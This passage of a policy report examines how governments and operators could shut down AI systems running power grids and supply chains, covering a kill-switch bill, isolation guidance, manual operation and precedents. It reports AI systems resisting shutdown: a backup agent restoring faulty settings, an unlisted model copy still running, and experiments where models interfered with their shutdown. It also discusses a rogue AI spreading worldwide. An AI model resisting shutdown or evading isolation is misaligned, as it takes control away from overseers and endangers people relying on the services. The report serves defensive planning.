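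An AI company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to reply. The order would stay in force throughout, and a failure to reply would count as a refusal. If the company used the full 48 hours, a mistaken order could last a week before the department corrected it. By then the dependent operator from the earlier cost model, which can run only 40% of a service worth $1 billion a day without the AI, would have lost $4.2 billion. The operator with the good fallback would have lost $0.2 billion, because it can restore full service without the AI in two days. Only the AI company could use the bill's appeal procedure, so the dependent operator, despite having the most to lose, would have to persuade the company to appeal or find another legal route.

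### Which systems the bill would miss

The bill applies only if training the AI used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The company must also offer the technology to others. These conditions fit the largest chatbot developers but exclude much of the AI that could move physical equipment.

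| System | Would the bill reach it? |
|---|---|
| A utility's agent running on a large developer's servers | Yes, through the developer |
| A large model that a utility has downloaded and runs itself | Perhaps on paper, but the developer can't stop the copy |
| A narrow controller that a supplier built for one utility | No |
| A company's own AI cooling its own data centres | No, unless it also sells the technology |

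A narrow controller may need only a tiny fraction of a chatbot's computing power, and it could still switch off a power plant. The department could change the definitions each year, so it might close part of this gap without a new law. But lowering the thresholds enough to cover a utility's pump controller would also bring in thousands of small companies, and the department must consider the burden on small businesses. A duty on operators, like the one in Montana's first draft, would fit these systems better.

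The AI INSIGHT Act, a Republican bill from November 2026, would let federal civilian agencies, as users of AI agents, see which agents are on their networks, restrict the agents' access and shut them off, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The bill covers the government's own systems, not privately run infrastructure.

The exception for structured testing creates another gap. Lieu and Moran cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for their bill, but the break-in began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) therefore questions whether the bill would have covered it.

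As of 26 November, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may improve in the next Congress, since Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post.

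### A shutdown under export law

The US government has already forced an AI offline without a law written for AI shutdowns. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order also applied to foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

The order applied only to foreign users, but the company couldn't separate them from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A developer that had to keep a model running for hospitals and power companies might face the same problem if it hadn't recorded which customers they were.

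The government partly corrected this. On 26 June it let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, including a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure and had waited two weeks for access. On 30 June the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

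The government was worried about people misusing the models for hacking, not about an AI escaping control, and the models weren't running power plants. The episode is still useful evidence about how a state shutdown might work. The order took effect within hours, before anyone outside the government could object.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company had a commercial interest in saying so. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

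### For and against state shutdown powers

Supporters can argue that the people best placed to stop an AI may have good reasons not to. The operator may fear blame for a blackout, and the developer would lose revenue. A government that receives reports from many companies may also be the first to notice that one model is failing everywhere. The sponsors of a kill-switch bill add that the Commerce Department had to use export law "awkwardly" in June because it had nothing more suitable (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

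They also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Voters who agree that the capability should exist may still disagree about who should be allowed to use it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that backs the bill, expects developers who can shut down their systems to win customers in higher-stakes markets. A utility might prefer a model with a reliable off switch, but it might be less keen on one that a government department could turn off during peak winter demand.

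One objection to a shutdown power is that governments might misuse it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government published neither the June order nor its reasons. Some people speculated that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. There is no proof of this, but the secrecy made the suspicion hard to dispel. The Kill Switch Act would improve on this by defining the incidents that justify an order, requiring a report to Congress and allowing an appeal to a federal court, but it wouldn't require the government to publish its reasons. A channel that can turn off a widely used model would also attract attackers, who might forge an order or steal the credentials for carrying one out.

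Wrongful shutdown is the more likely problem, because a government can make an honest mistake. The bill would give the power to order a shutdown to the homeland security secretary, who suspected AI in the November 2026 outages, apparently wrongly. The secretary would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred, so a general suspicion like that would not have been enough. But a court might not review the secretary's determination for weeks.

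Even a justified order can be too broad. Suppose 20 utilities use the same faulty model, each providing a service worth $1 billion a day. Stopping the AI costs $0.2 billion at each of the 15 utilities with a good fallback and $12 billion at each of the five that depend on it. Shutting the model down everywhere therefore costs 15 × 0.2 + 5 × 12 = $63 billion. If the fault threatens $200 billion of damage, spread evenly across the utilities, a full shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster exceeds about 32% (63 / 200). Stopping the AI at the 15 alone costs $3 billion and protects against $150 billion of damage, so it is worthwhile if the chance exceeds 2% (3 / 150). The other five could keep the AI under tighter limits while they prepare to do without it.

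The figures are invented, and a hostile AI might spread from the five utilities to the rest, which would be a reason to stop it everywhere. But to give the narrower order, the government has to know which utilities can cope without the model. Montana's first draft would have required operators to test that every year, but not to send anyone the results. The Kill Switch Act would collect incident reports from developers, but they don't know which utilities can cope either.

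## Switching the AI off without losing the service

When a trading program goes wrong, its owner can stop it. The owner may still hold unwanted shares, but the program buys no more and other traders carry on. On a power grid, however, supply has to match demand every second, so when an AI stops setting the output of power plants, something else has to take over.

How quickly that must happen depends on the grid's spare capacity. The imagined 20 GW grid has 800 MW of reserve. If staff hold back 600 MW to cover the loss of the largest plant, they have 200 MW to spare. Suppose demand is rising by 20 MW a minute early in the evening, and the AI's plants were supposed to supply half of the increase. If staff freeze the AI, its plants stay at their current output and the shortfall grows by 10 MW a minute, so the spare 200 MW lasts 20 minutes. If the AI had already set its plants' output 100 MW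 too low, the spare capacity lasts only 10 minutes. At three in the morning, when demand is flat, staff might have hours.

Staff may need 15 to 30 minutes just to understand the state of the system, so in the evening they could easily run out of time. The grid therefore needs a simple automatic controller that can take over at once, so that staff can use the following hour to work out what happened.

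### The order of work

No official guidance appears to set out a sequence for switching off an AI in a control room. Practice for cyberattacks and equipment faults suggests this one, once someone with the authority to do so has given the order:

1. Freeze the AI's authority, so that the equipment ignores any new settings from it.
2. Hand over to the fallback, and confirm on the meters that the plants follow it.
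3. Cut the AI's connections to the equipment, cancel its passwords and disable anything that would restart it.
4. Save its logs, settings and instructions before anyone restarts or deletes anything.
5. Check that it has stopped, including any copies that nobody had listed.

The freeze comes first because it takes a second and staff can easily undo it after a false alarm. But it keeps the last settings in force, which is a problem if those settings are what's wrong. The operator can prepare for this by storing a recent set of safe settings for each plant, though these may no longer be safe a few hours later.

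Handing over control before cutting the connections keeps plant controllers supplied with targets. A controller that stops receiving them might hold its output, drop to a preset level or shut the plant down, depending on how engineers configured it. If a dozen plants shut down together, that alone could cause a blackout. The operator should find out beforehand what each controller does when it loses its targets, preferably by disconnecting one plant at a quiet time.

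Saving the records can wait until the grid is stable, but it has to come before the repair, because restarting a computer erases its memory. Someone other than the people running the grid should save them. The last step matters most in cases like the gas-plant fault, where a backup had been forgotten. Staff can repeat the 5 MW override test on one plant. They should keep looking for copies of the AI afterwards, since OpenAI found another version of its model running ten days after it began stopping its tests.

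If the AI seems to be working against staff, they should do the first three steps at the same time, because a freeze might warn it and a slow handover would give it time to interfere. This is practical only if the operator has a simple controller ready to take over at any moment, as runtime assurance provides. Without one, staff have to choose between leaving the plants uncontrolled for a few minutes and leaving the AI in control for a few minutes longer. With enough reserve, leaving the plants uncontrolled is probably safer.

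### Isolating the vital systems

The most detailed official advice on cutting connections is the CI Fortify guide to isolating vital systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published it in July 2026 with CISA, the FBI and other partners. The guide is meant for cyberattacks, but an operator that needs to cut off an AI has much of the same work to do.

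An operator first identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service. A power company, for example, would leave out billing and keep the controls for its substations. The operator also identifies the customers that other people depend on, such as hospitals or military bases, and decides how much power or water they must receive.

Next, it lists every connection between those vital systems and anything else: office networks, suppliers' remote access, the internet, cloud services and other utilities. For each one, it records who owns the other end, what information passes through and how long the service can run without the connection. Then it chooses where staff will disconnect the vital systems and builds the disconnection points.

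The agencies strongly prefer physically disconnecting the vital systems, which requires that they share no switches, routers or computers with other networks. They call separation by software settings minimally effective and accept it only as a temporary measure. This advice suits AI well, because an AI with administrator access to network equipment could reverse a software setting but couldn't reconnect an unplugged cable.

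Physical separation isn't always possible. A company with hundreds of substations may have to use a telecoms carrier's lines. In that case, the agencies recommend strong encryption, using equipment that the operator controls.

A cut is most likely to go wrong because of hidden dependencies. The vital systems may rely on an office server to check passwords, look up addresses, keep clocks in step or store backups. An operator could cut off the AI and then find that staff can't log in to the fallback, because the cut also separated it from the password server. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* lists software licences as another problem, since a program that must contact its supplier to confirm its licence could stop working a few days into the isolation. Backup generators and cooling also need checking, because a vital computer won't run for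 long without cooling, even if its network still works.

The guide includes an example five-stage plan for a fictional electricity transmission company. It does not cover AI at any stage, but the likely effects are easy to work out.

| Stage | Likely effect on an AI |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop remote workers from reaching the OT network | Blocks an AI that uses a remote worker's login |
| 2. Stop on-site staff from reaching it through other networks | Blocks an AI assistant on an office computer |
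| 3. Cut all links between OT and other networks | Removes any AI in the cloud or the business network |
| 4. Cut the less important links to other OT networks | Limits the spread of a fault between sites or companies |
| 5. Isolate the vital systems completely | Leaves an AI inside them running |

The last row shows where the comparison with cyberattacks fails. The plan keeps an outsider out, but an AI that sets the output of power plants may be installed on the same network as their controllers. Complete isolation would then leave the AI connected to the equipment and cut off everyone else. The operator needs another isolation point, between the AI and the controllers. The guide does also recommend cutting connections inside critical networks, to contain an attack that has already got in.

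The agencies advise setting the trigger for each stage in advance, keeping a paper copy of the plan, and testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only one or two may miss a dependency. A paper copy is also useful because the AI can't read or alter it. Once the systems are isolated, staff should keep checking that they stay isolated, for instance with a program that regularly tries to connect from one side to the other and raises an alarm if it succeeds.

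### Staying isolated for months

An isolated operator may have to stay isolated for months. An earlier version of the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), sets a target of three months. CISA, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, advises preparing for "weeks to months" of unreliable telephone, internet and supplier connections.

Suppliers' support, remote monitoring and cloud-hosted tools may all disappear during that time, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. An operator that relies on cloud AI would therefore lose it in any serious cyberattack, even if the AI was working properly. An operator that can't manage without that AI can't follow the guidance. A full isolation drill therefore also tests whether the operator can cope without its cloud AI, but not whether it can cope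 without an AI installed inside the vital network.

Isolating a system means that people must do by hand whatever used to pass automatically between it and other networks. A grid operator might lose the readings from neighbouring grids that it uses to balance supply and demand. Software misses its security updates, and staff carry data in and out on memory sticks that may be infected. The Australian agency expects that some operators will struggle at first to isolate their vital systems completely, and CISA describes isolation as a planning objective for the next few years, so it would be unwise to assume that most operators can do it now.

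### A pause of five seconds

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced the start of the "flash crash" to a program that one firm was using to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index.

By 2:45 pm the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. According to passages of the final report quoted by Mother Jones (2010), sellers who wanted to reduce their holdings had sold over 80,000 contracts in total, while buyers who wanted to keep what they bought had taken only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to rise.

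The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in praising its own rule, but the regulators' timeline supports its account. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original program kept selling until 2:51, into a rising market. So the fall ended while the program that set it off was still running, and before anyone had established the cause.

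This suggests that when several AI systems are reacting to one another, briefly slowing them down or separating them may be enough. If four ordering agents in a supply chain start amplifying one another's orders, a rule could hold every unusually large order for a day, without anyone having to work out which agent was at fault.

The pause covered only one market, and at about the same time buyers also began to run short in individual shares. Regulators at first suspected that slowdowns on the New York Stock Exchange had made things worse because other exchanges had no matching rule, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. Similarly, if one grid company freezes its AI and its neighbours don't, the neighbours' systems may react to the change. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later found the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short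 if major news broke.

A grid can't pause the electricity supply for five seconds while people decide what to do. The nearest equivalent is to freeze the AI's settings and let the reserves cover any gap between supply and demand, which works for 10 to 20 minutes in the evening example.

### A repair that made things worse

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no such pause on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* describes how the firm's automatic system for sending customers' orders to the exchanges went wrong as soon as the market opened.

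The system ran on eight servers. Knight had installed new code on seven of them, but a technician had missed the eighth. The new code used a setting that, in the old code, activated a function Knight had abandoned years before. On the eighth server, that function started running. It no longer kept track of how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, while handling 212 small customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades, involving over 397 million shares.

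Staff tried to find and fix the problem while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This brought back the old function there too, and the faulty orders increased. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault. The SEC found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

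Knight could have stopped the system in the first minute, losing some business, and diagnosed the fault afterwards. This is the reason to freeze an AI's authority before trying to repair it. The case also shows that going back to an earlier version can be dangerous. An older AI model may have worked well last year, but the equipment, settings and other software around it have changed since then. It would be safer to move to a fallback that staff have tested recently, and to try the older model somewhere it can't affect the equipment.

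No AI was involved at Knight, and the system wasn't resisting anyone. Staff caused all of this damage themselves, with fixed code they could read.

### Accidents and opponents

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher argues that accidents and resistance need different responses. When an accident causes the loss of control, the harm comes from systems that move too fast or depend on one another too closely, and it ends once something separates them. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are preset automatic rules that trip at a measured limit and are easy to reset. Examples include the pause in 2010, the relays that disconnect parts of a grid when the frequency is abnormal, and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor.

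An AI that resists being switched off will adapt to whatever people do. For this case, Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps, borrowing from the theory of nuclear crises. Under this plan, people authorise each step, and more drastic steps need approval from higher levels of government. Each step stays in force until people have confirmed that the threat is gone.

Both kinds of response come in three classes, according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

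| Class | Extent | After an accident | Against an AI that resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to one facility | Automatic stops, limits on how fast the AI can act, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns across industries, separation of national networks | Shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network |
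| 2 | Widespread shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries at once | Shutting down power and production |

Most control-room faults would be Class 0. The gas-plant fault probably belongs there in version A, where an engineer disconnects the backup after 40 minutes. Version B, with a dozen plants running by telephone for two weeks, is harder to place. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries are unclear.

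Circuit breakers are generally a bad fit for Class 2, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. Even at Class 1, some of the listed measures aren't circuit breakers, since they rely on a regulator giving an order. Gruetzemacher also wants a circuit breaker to disconnect by default if it fails. On a grid, this has to mean disconnecting the AI and not the power plants, or a faulty circuit breaker could cause a blackout.

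The framework fits one kind of accident poorly. Gruetzemacher counts the slow loss of control through years of growing dependence as accidental, which would make circuit breakers the recommended response. But no measurement crosses a limit that would trip the breaker, and cutting off a system that people can't do without would hurt them. They would first have to rebuild the fallback, which might take years.

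Staff may not know at first whether they face an accident or an opponent. In the gas-plant case, the backup agent seems to be resisting them when it restores the bad settings. Gruetzemacher notes that the framework lacks an explanation of how to tell the two apart. Governments would have a similar problem. In *Infinite Potential*, a RAND exercise, people playing the US president's security advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Finding out who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

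Operators can partly avoid the problem by having the AI stop automatically and immediately, as they would for an accident, but requiring people to check before its authority is restored, as they would for an opponent. Where the fallback is good, this caution costs little. For an AI that saves $1,500 an hour, each extra day off costs $36,000.

It is still uncertain how much weight to give the risk of an AI resisting shutdown, because the evidence comes mainly from computer experiments rather than from infrastructure. In experiments that Schlatter and colleagues published in 2025, for example, some models interfered with their own shutdown, but newer models have since replaced them.

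### Stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

Cutting one company's connections wouldn't help much against an AI that had copied itself onto computers around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures the United States might take quickly and alone if such an AI threatened a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher reviewed the paper and builds on its ideas, so their views aren't fully independent.

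The most extreme measure is to explode nuclear warheads in space, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 to cover the United States without Alaska and Hawaii, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

Nobody knows how much damage the pulse would do. A windowless building with metal walls weakens it about tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that the measure may not be viable.

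Shutting down the internet could slow an AI's spread, and there are several ways to attempt it:

- The largest networks could stop announcing the routes by which data reaches them. Most of these networks are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes.
- Authorities could disable the 13 root servers at the top of the internet's address book. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But many computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would work for about another day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly.
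- People could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables under the sea. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important buildings and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. It wouldn't stop all of it, since there are over 1,000 such buildings, hundreds of cables, and many private links and satellites.

None of these would remove the AI from the computers it already occupied. People would have to do that separately, and organise the work without the internet.

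The third measure is to use other software against the AI. One kind of program would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Another would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two measures, but nobody has built them. A program that hunts the rogue AI might need as much freedom as its target to succeed, and people could then lose control of that program too. Its main advantage is that it could openly use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

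Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention and advance planning with other countries more important. Somani and colleagues also think that containing a loss of control will require advances in technical AI safety. This pessimism doesn't apply to a faulty agent in one control room. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and expects them to be the better option when people know where the AI is.

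### When the response does more harm than the AI

In 2021, attackers broke into the office IT of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The company shut down all 8,850 kilometres of the pipeline as a precaution, and parts of the region were short of fuel for a week. The Australian Signals Directorate uses the case to show how closely operational technology and office IT depend on each other. The fuel stopped flowing because of the company's shutdown, which may have been reasonable given what it knew. If the company had been able to cut off the office network and confirm that the pipeline's controls were clean, it might have kept pumping.

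An operator could make a similar mistake with AI. If an agent that only writes maintenance reports starts producing nonsense, staff can ignore the reports and switch it off. Isolating the whole control network would put the power supply at risk to stop an agent that couldn't affect it. Likewise, shutting down the grocery company's entire ordering system would leave 1,000 customers without food, when its delivery agent had dropped only 50.

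False alarms are expensive when they trigger drastic automatic responses. In the earlier cost examples, suspending one AI's authority for four hours cost $6,000, while shutting down a model at 20 utilities cost $63 billion. If an automatic rule shut the model down everywhere by mistake once in 20 years, the mistaken shutdowns would cost an average of more than $3 billion a year.

A response can also do more harm to people than to the AI. Vermeer warns that if a rogue AI had backups or shielded equipment, an electromagnetic pulse that destroyed power and communications would leave people less able to fight it. Shutting down a cloud region could do similar harm on a smaller scale, since hospitals, water companies and telephone networks may use the same data centres as the AI. An operator that plans to run its plants by telephone should check whether the telephones would still work after the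 shutdown.

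## Running the service without the AI

Once the AI is off, the fallback controllers and the staff have to run the service. If the operator's ordinary control computers still work, staff may hardly notice the difference. The job is harder if those computers are also unavailable, because the AI could reach them or because isolation cut them off. The service then depends on manual operation, which here means people working the equipment on site and taking instructions by telephone.

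### A grid run by telephone

The US energy regulator (FERC, 2017) asked eight organisations that run parts of the grid how they would restore power after a blackout if their control computers had also failed. All eight said they could do it, but more slowly and with more people. They had volunteered and were describing their own plans, so their answers are probably optimistic.

The control room phones a crew at a substation. The crew opens or closes a breaker by hand, reads the voltage and phones it back. Power-plant staff watch the frequency and adjust their own output. Some companies post "pinners" in the control room, who stick coloured pins into a paper diagram to show which lines are live. If 40 substations each report every half hour and a call lasts two minutes, the calls take 160 minutes of staff time an hour, enough to occupy three people full time.

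Staff also need wider safety margins when their readings are old. Suppose a line can carry 500 MW and its load might rise by 60 MW between two phone calls. Staff then have to keep the load below 440 MW, though live readings would let them run closer to the limit. They also lose the program that continually calculates what would happen if another line failed, so engineers have to run those studies separately. Some of FERC's participants might keep restored areas apart as small independent grids, so that one mistake couldn't black out all of them.

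People can take over switching, reading voltages, tracking spare capacity and instructing large plants, but not work that involves thousands of devices. For example, 10,000 home batteries of 5 kW each can supply 50 MW, about as much as a small gas plant. Staff can change the gas plant's output with one two-minute call. At two minutes per call, one person would need 333 hours to phone all 10,000 battery owners, and making the change within five minutes would require 4,000 callers.

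The batteries could still help if someone had built in a fixed rule beforehand, so that each one measures the frequency at its own socket, charges when it is high and discharges when it is low. Without that rule, staff would have to leave the batteries idle and balance the grid with gas plants. That works only if the plants are still open, and the operator may have closed them because the AI was balancing the grid well with batteries.

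### A supply chain run on paper

A wholesaler with 5,000 products and 200 shops has up to a million quantities to decide. Nobody can do that by hand, so people have to reduce the number of decisions. They can send every shop what it received in the same week last month (a fixed allocation), and they can stop handling most product lines.

If clerks at the grocery company with 1,000 customers need ten minutes to write down each 40-item order over the phone, 1,000 orders take 167 hours, which is a day's work for about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If customers can only choose one of three standard boxes, a call takes perhaps a minute and the work needs about two people. Some customers will get food they don't want, and some of it will go to waste.

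### Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened breakers. At one company, staff watched the cursor move across the screen by itself. About 225,000 customers lost power and over 50 substations were affected, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) counted at least 27 substations but described that figure as too low.

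The attackers also ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations, so even a repaired control room couldn't have operated the breakers. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, which restored power to every customer within three to six hours, according to SANS, a security training organisation. But Idaho National Laboratory found that the companies were still operating the substations by hand more than two months later.

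This was possible because the breakers could be operated on site and the companies still employed people who knew how to do it. It also helped that these companies only deliver electricity, so the crews didn't have to match supply with demand across the country. SANS points out that a distribution grid that loses only its control computers keeps supplying power, because the breakers stay as they are until something moves them.

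A grid that relied heavily on AI might not stay stable in this way. If an AI had been adjusting solar panels and batteries every few minutes, its last settings would soon be wrong. The company might also have laid off its field crews. SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large areas by hand. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* advises operators to plan as if the control system were actively working against safe operation. CISA had hackers in mind, but the advice would also apply to a hostile AI.

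### Norsk Hydro, 2019

A cyberattack on 19 March 2019 affected the whole of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. In an early update, Hydro reported that its Norwegian smelters were running as normal with more manual work, while several plants that shape the metal had stopped. Two days after the attack, the unit that makes components for carmakers and builders was at 50% of capacity, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The other four business areas produced close to normal, but with a lot of extra labour. Staff checked every PC and server and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups. It is less clear how long the manual work went on.

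The difference between the units probably comes from what they make. A smelter produces much the same metal every day, so staff can keep using yesterday's settings. Staff at a plant that makes components need to know which shape each customer ordered. Hydro said the stoppages happened because plants could not connect to their production systems.

The smelters were only partly manual, so some of their automatic control presumably still worked. If an AI controlled each furnace, staff could return to the previous day's settings only if someone had recorded them. Even recorded settings might be useless if the AI had been changing them every hour to suit the raw material.

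### UNFI, 2025

United Natural Foods (UNFI), a US wholesaler whose customers include Whole Foods, detected an intrusion on 5 June 2025. It took some of its systems offline and processed orders by hand. Of the three cases, this is the closest to deliberately switching off an AI. Most of its distribution centres were shipping and receiving again by 13 June, and electronic ordering and invoicing were back by 26 June, according to UNFI's updates (2025). In the meantime, local news showed empty shelves in grocery stores (The Record's *United Natural Foods says week-long cyber incident will impact quarterly income*).

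UNFI kept roughly 80% of its normal sales in the three weeks to 26 June, if all the lost sales fell in that period. The company estimated its lost sales at $350–400 million (Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025*, 2025). Sales in the previous quarter were $8.1 billion (Progressive Grocer's *UNFI Back to Normal Operations After Cyberattack*), or about $620 million a week. The first week was probably much worse than the average. Manual work cost about $20 million in extra labour, spoilage and inefficiency, or nearly $1 million a day.

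The food, lorries and warehouse staff were still there, and only the information about who wanted what was lost. With an AI, more information could be lost. Some warehouses store goods wherever there is room, and only the software has a record of where everything is. If it stopped, staff would have to search the aisles for each item. If each shop also used an AI agent to order stock, a clerk who phoned the shop might find that nobody there knew what it needed.

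### 336 people for forty substations

Suppose a grid operator has 40 vital substations and wants two people at each around the clock, so that neither works alone near high voltage. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The operator needs 40 × 2 × 4.2 = 336 people, before allowing for leave and sickness. At the 1,700 working hours a year assumed earlier for control-room posts, it needs about 412.

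Most of FERC's participants plan on 12-hour shifts in an emergency, with 16 hours as the maximum. Working two 12-hour shifts a day, 160 people could cover all 40 substations, but each of them would work 84 hours a week, which may be tolerable for a few days. At 40 hours a week, the same 160 people could staff only 19 substations.

Not every substation needs people all the time. One of FERC's participants would keep crews permanently at "base" substations and have other crews patrol the rest on fixed routes. If ten of 40 substations are bases and ten two-person patrols each cover three of the others, the operator needs 20 pairs on duty instead of 40, which takes a total staff of 168. The drawback is that a patrol may be half an hour's drive away when control room staff need a breaker opened at one of its substations.

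### Whom to serve first

Manual operation often can't supply everyone, so the operator has to choose. The operator can choose better by asking how soon each customer's loss of supply does serious harm, and whether the service itself depends on that customer. Importance alone is a poor guide, because some important customers can manage without supply for a while. FERC's participants give priority to nuclear plants, which need outside power, and to the pumping stations that keep natural gas moving. Gas-fired power plants may depend on that gas.

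Take an imagined city that normally uses 500 MW and can get 200 MW under manual operation.

| Customers | Demand | Their own backup lasts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pumping station for the power plants | 10 MW | No backup | Supply at once |
| Telephone network | 10 MW | 8 hours | Supply within 4 hours |
| Water and sewage | 40 MW | 12 hours | Supply within 8 hours |
| Hospitals | 30 MW | 48 hours | Supply within 24 hours |
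| Homes | 310 MW | No backup | A third at a time, for 8 hours each |
| Offices and factories | 100 MW | Varies | Wait |

The first four groups need 90 MW, which leaves 110 MW for homes. A third of the homes use about 103 MW, so each home can have power for eight hours a day. The hospitals come fourth because their generators give the crews time to deal with the waterworks first. If a hospital's generator fails, that hospital has to move up the list at once.

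A real list would be more complicated. Crews at a substation switch whole lines, so supplying a hospital usually means supplying everyone else on its line. Homes that have been without heating for hours also draw more power than usual when first reconnected, so 103 MW may not be enough.

The operator can turn the list into targets for a reduced service. For example, it could supply the first four groups within 24 hours, then every home for eight hours a day, and sustain this for weeks to months, the planning period in the CI Fortify guidance. The operator should tell customers these targets, because a hospital that expects power after six hours may not store enough fuel for 24. Setting the targets early also spares tired staff from arguing with the customers who phone most often.

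A food supplier can rank its products in a similar way, with baby formula and food for special diets ahead of biscuits. It also has to decide which customers to keep supplying. The cheapest plan would drop the 50 remote households first, as the delivery agent did, though those households probably have the fewest other places to buy food.

### How manual operation breaks down

Telephones are the most serious weakness. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System and Supervisory Control* (2017), an industry group's study, describes a survey in which voice communication ranked above every other capability, including monitoring and control of the transmission lines. In Ukraine, the attackers had scheduled the backup power for a telephone system to switch off, and flooded one company's call centre with calls. Even without an attacker, mobile networks may be overloaded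 in a large blackout. Satellite phones have a delay that makes conversation awkward, and they may run short of capacity when demand is high. A company radio network avoids some of these problems if it doesn't run through the computers that have been cut off.

Crews wear out during manual operation, partly because most substations have no food, many have no water or toilets, and nearby hotels may have no power. NATF adds that manual operation uses people who would otherwise be repairing the system, and can't go on indefinitely. The longer it lasts, the fewer tasks staff can keep doing by hand, so an operator should decide early which ones to drop.

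A crew that arrives safely may still be unable to work without drawings. If the only current diagram is on an office server, the crew may not be able to reach it once systems have been isolated. An old paper copy can be worse than none, since it might show a line as disconnected when it is live. Some of FERC's participants keep current paper diagrams at the substations, and one has its crews carry the restoration procedures in their vehicles.

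Some equipment has no manual control. The Ukrainian crews could close their breakers by hand, but a newer device may have only a touchscreen that runs on software. The attackers in Ukraine wiped at least one control screen built into substation equipment. Operators can require a handle or push-button when they buy equipment, which is much easier than adding one later.

Backup power also runs out. Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, after which a crew may need a generator. One of FERC's participants warned that fuel lorries might be trapped in a garage whose door needs electricity. People are unlikely to spot a problem like this in a written plan, which is a good reason to practise switching to manual operation in drills, as the law firm Crowell & Moring advises, based on CISA's guidance.

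### Whether it is worth paying for

Maintaining manual capacity is expensive if it means keeping extra staff on standby for emergencies. At $150,000 each, 412 extra staff would cost about $62 million a year. If being able to work by hand saved $60 million each time the operator needed it, that would have to happen about once a year to cover the cost of the staff. The objection that rare use doesn't justify the expense is therefore right about standby crews.

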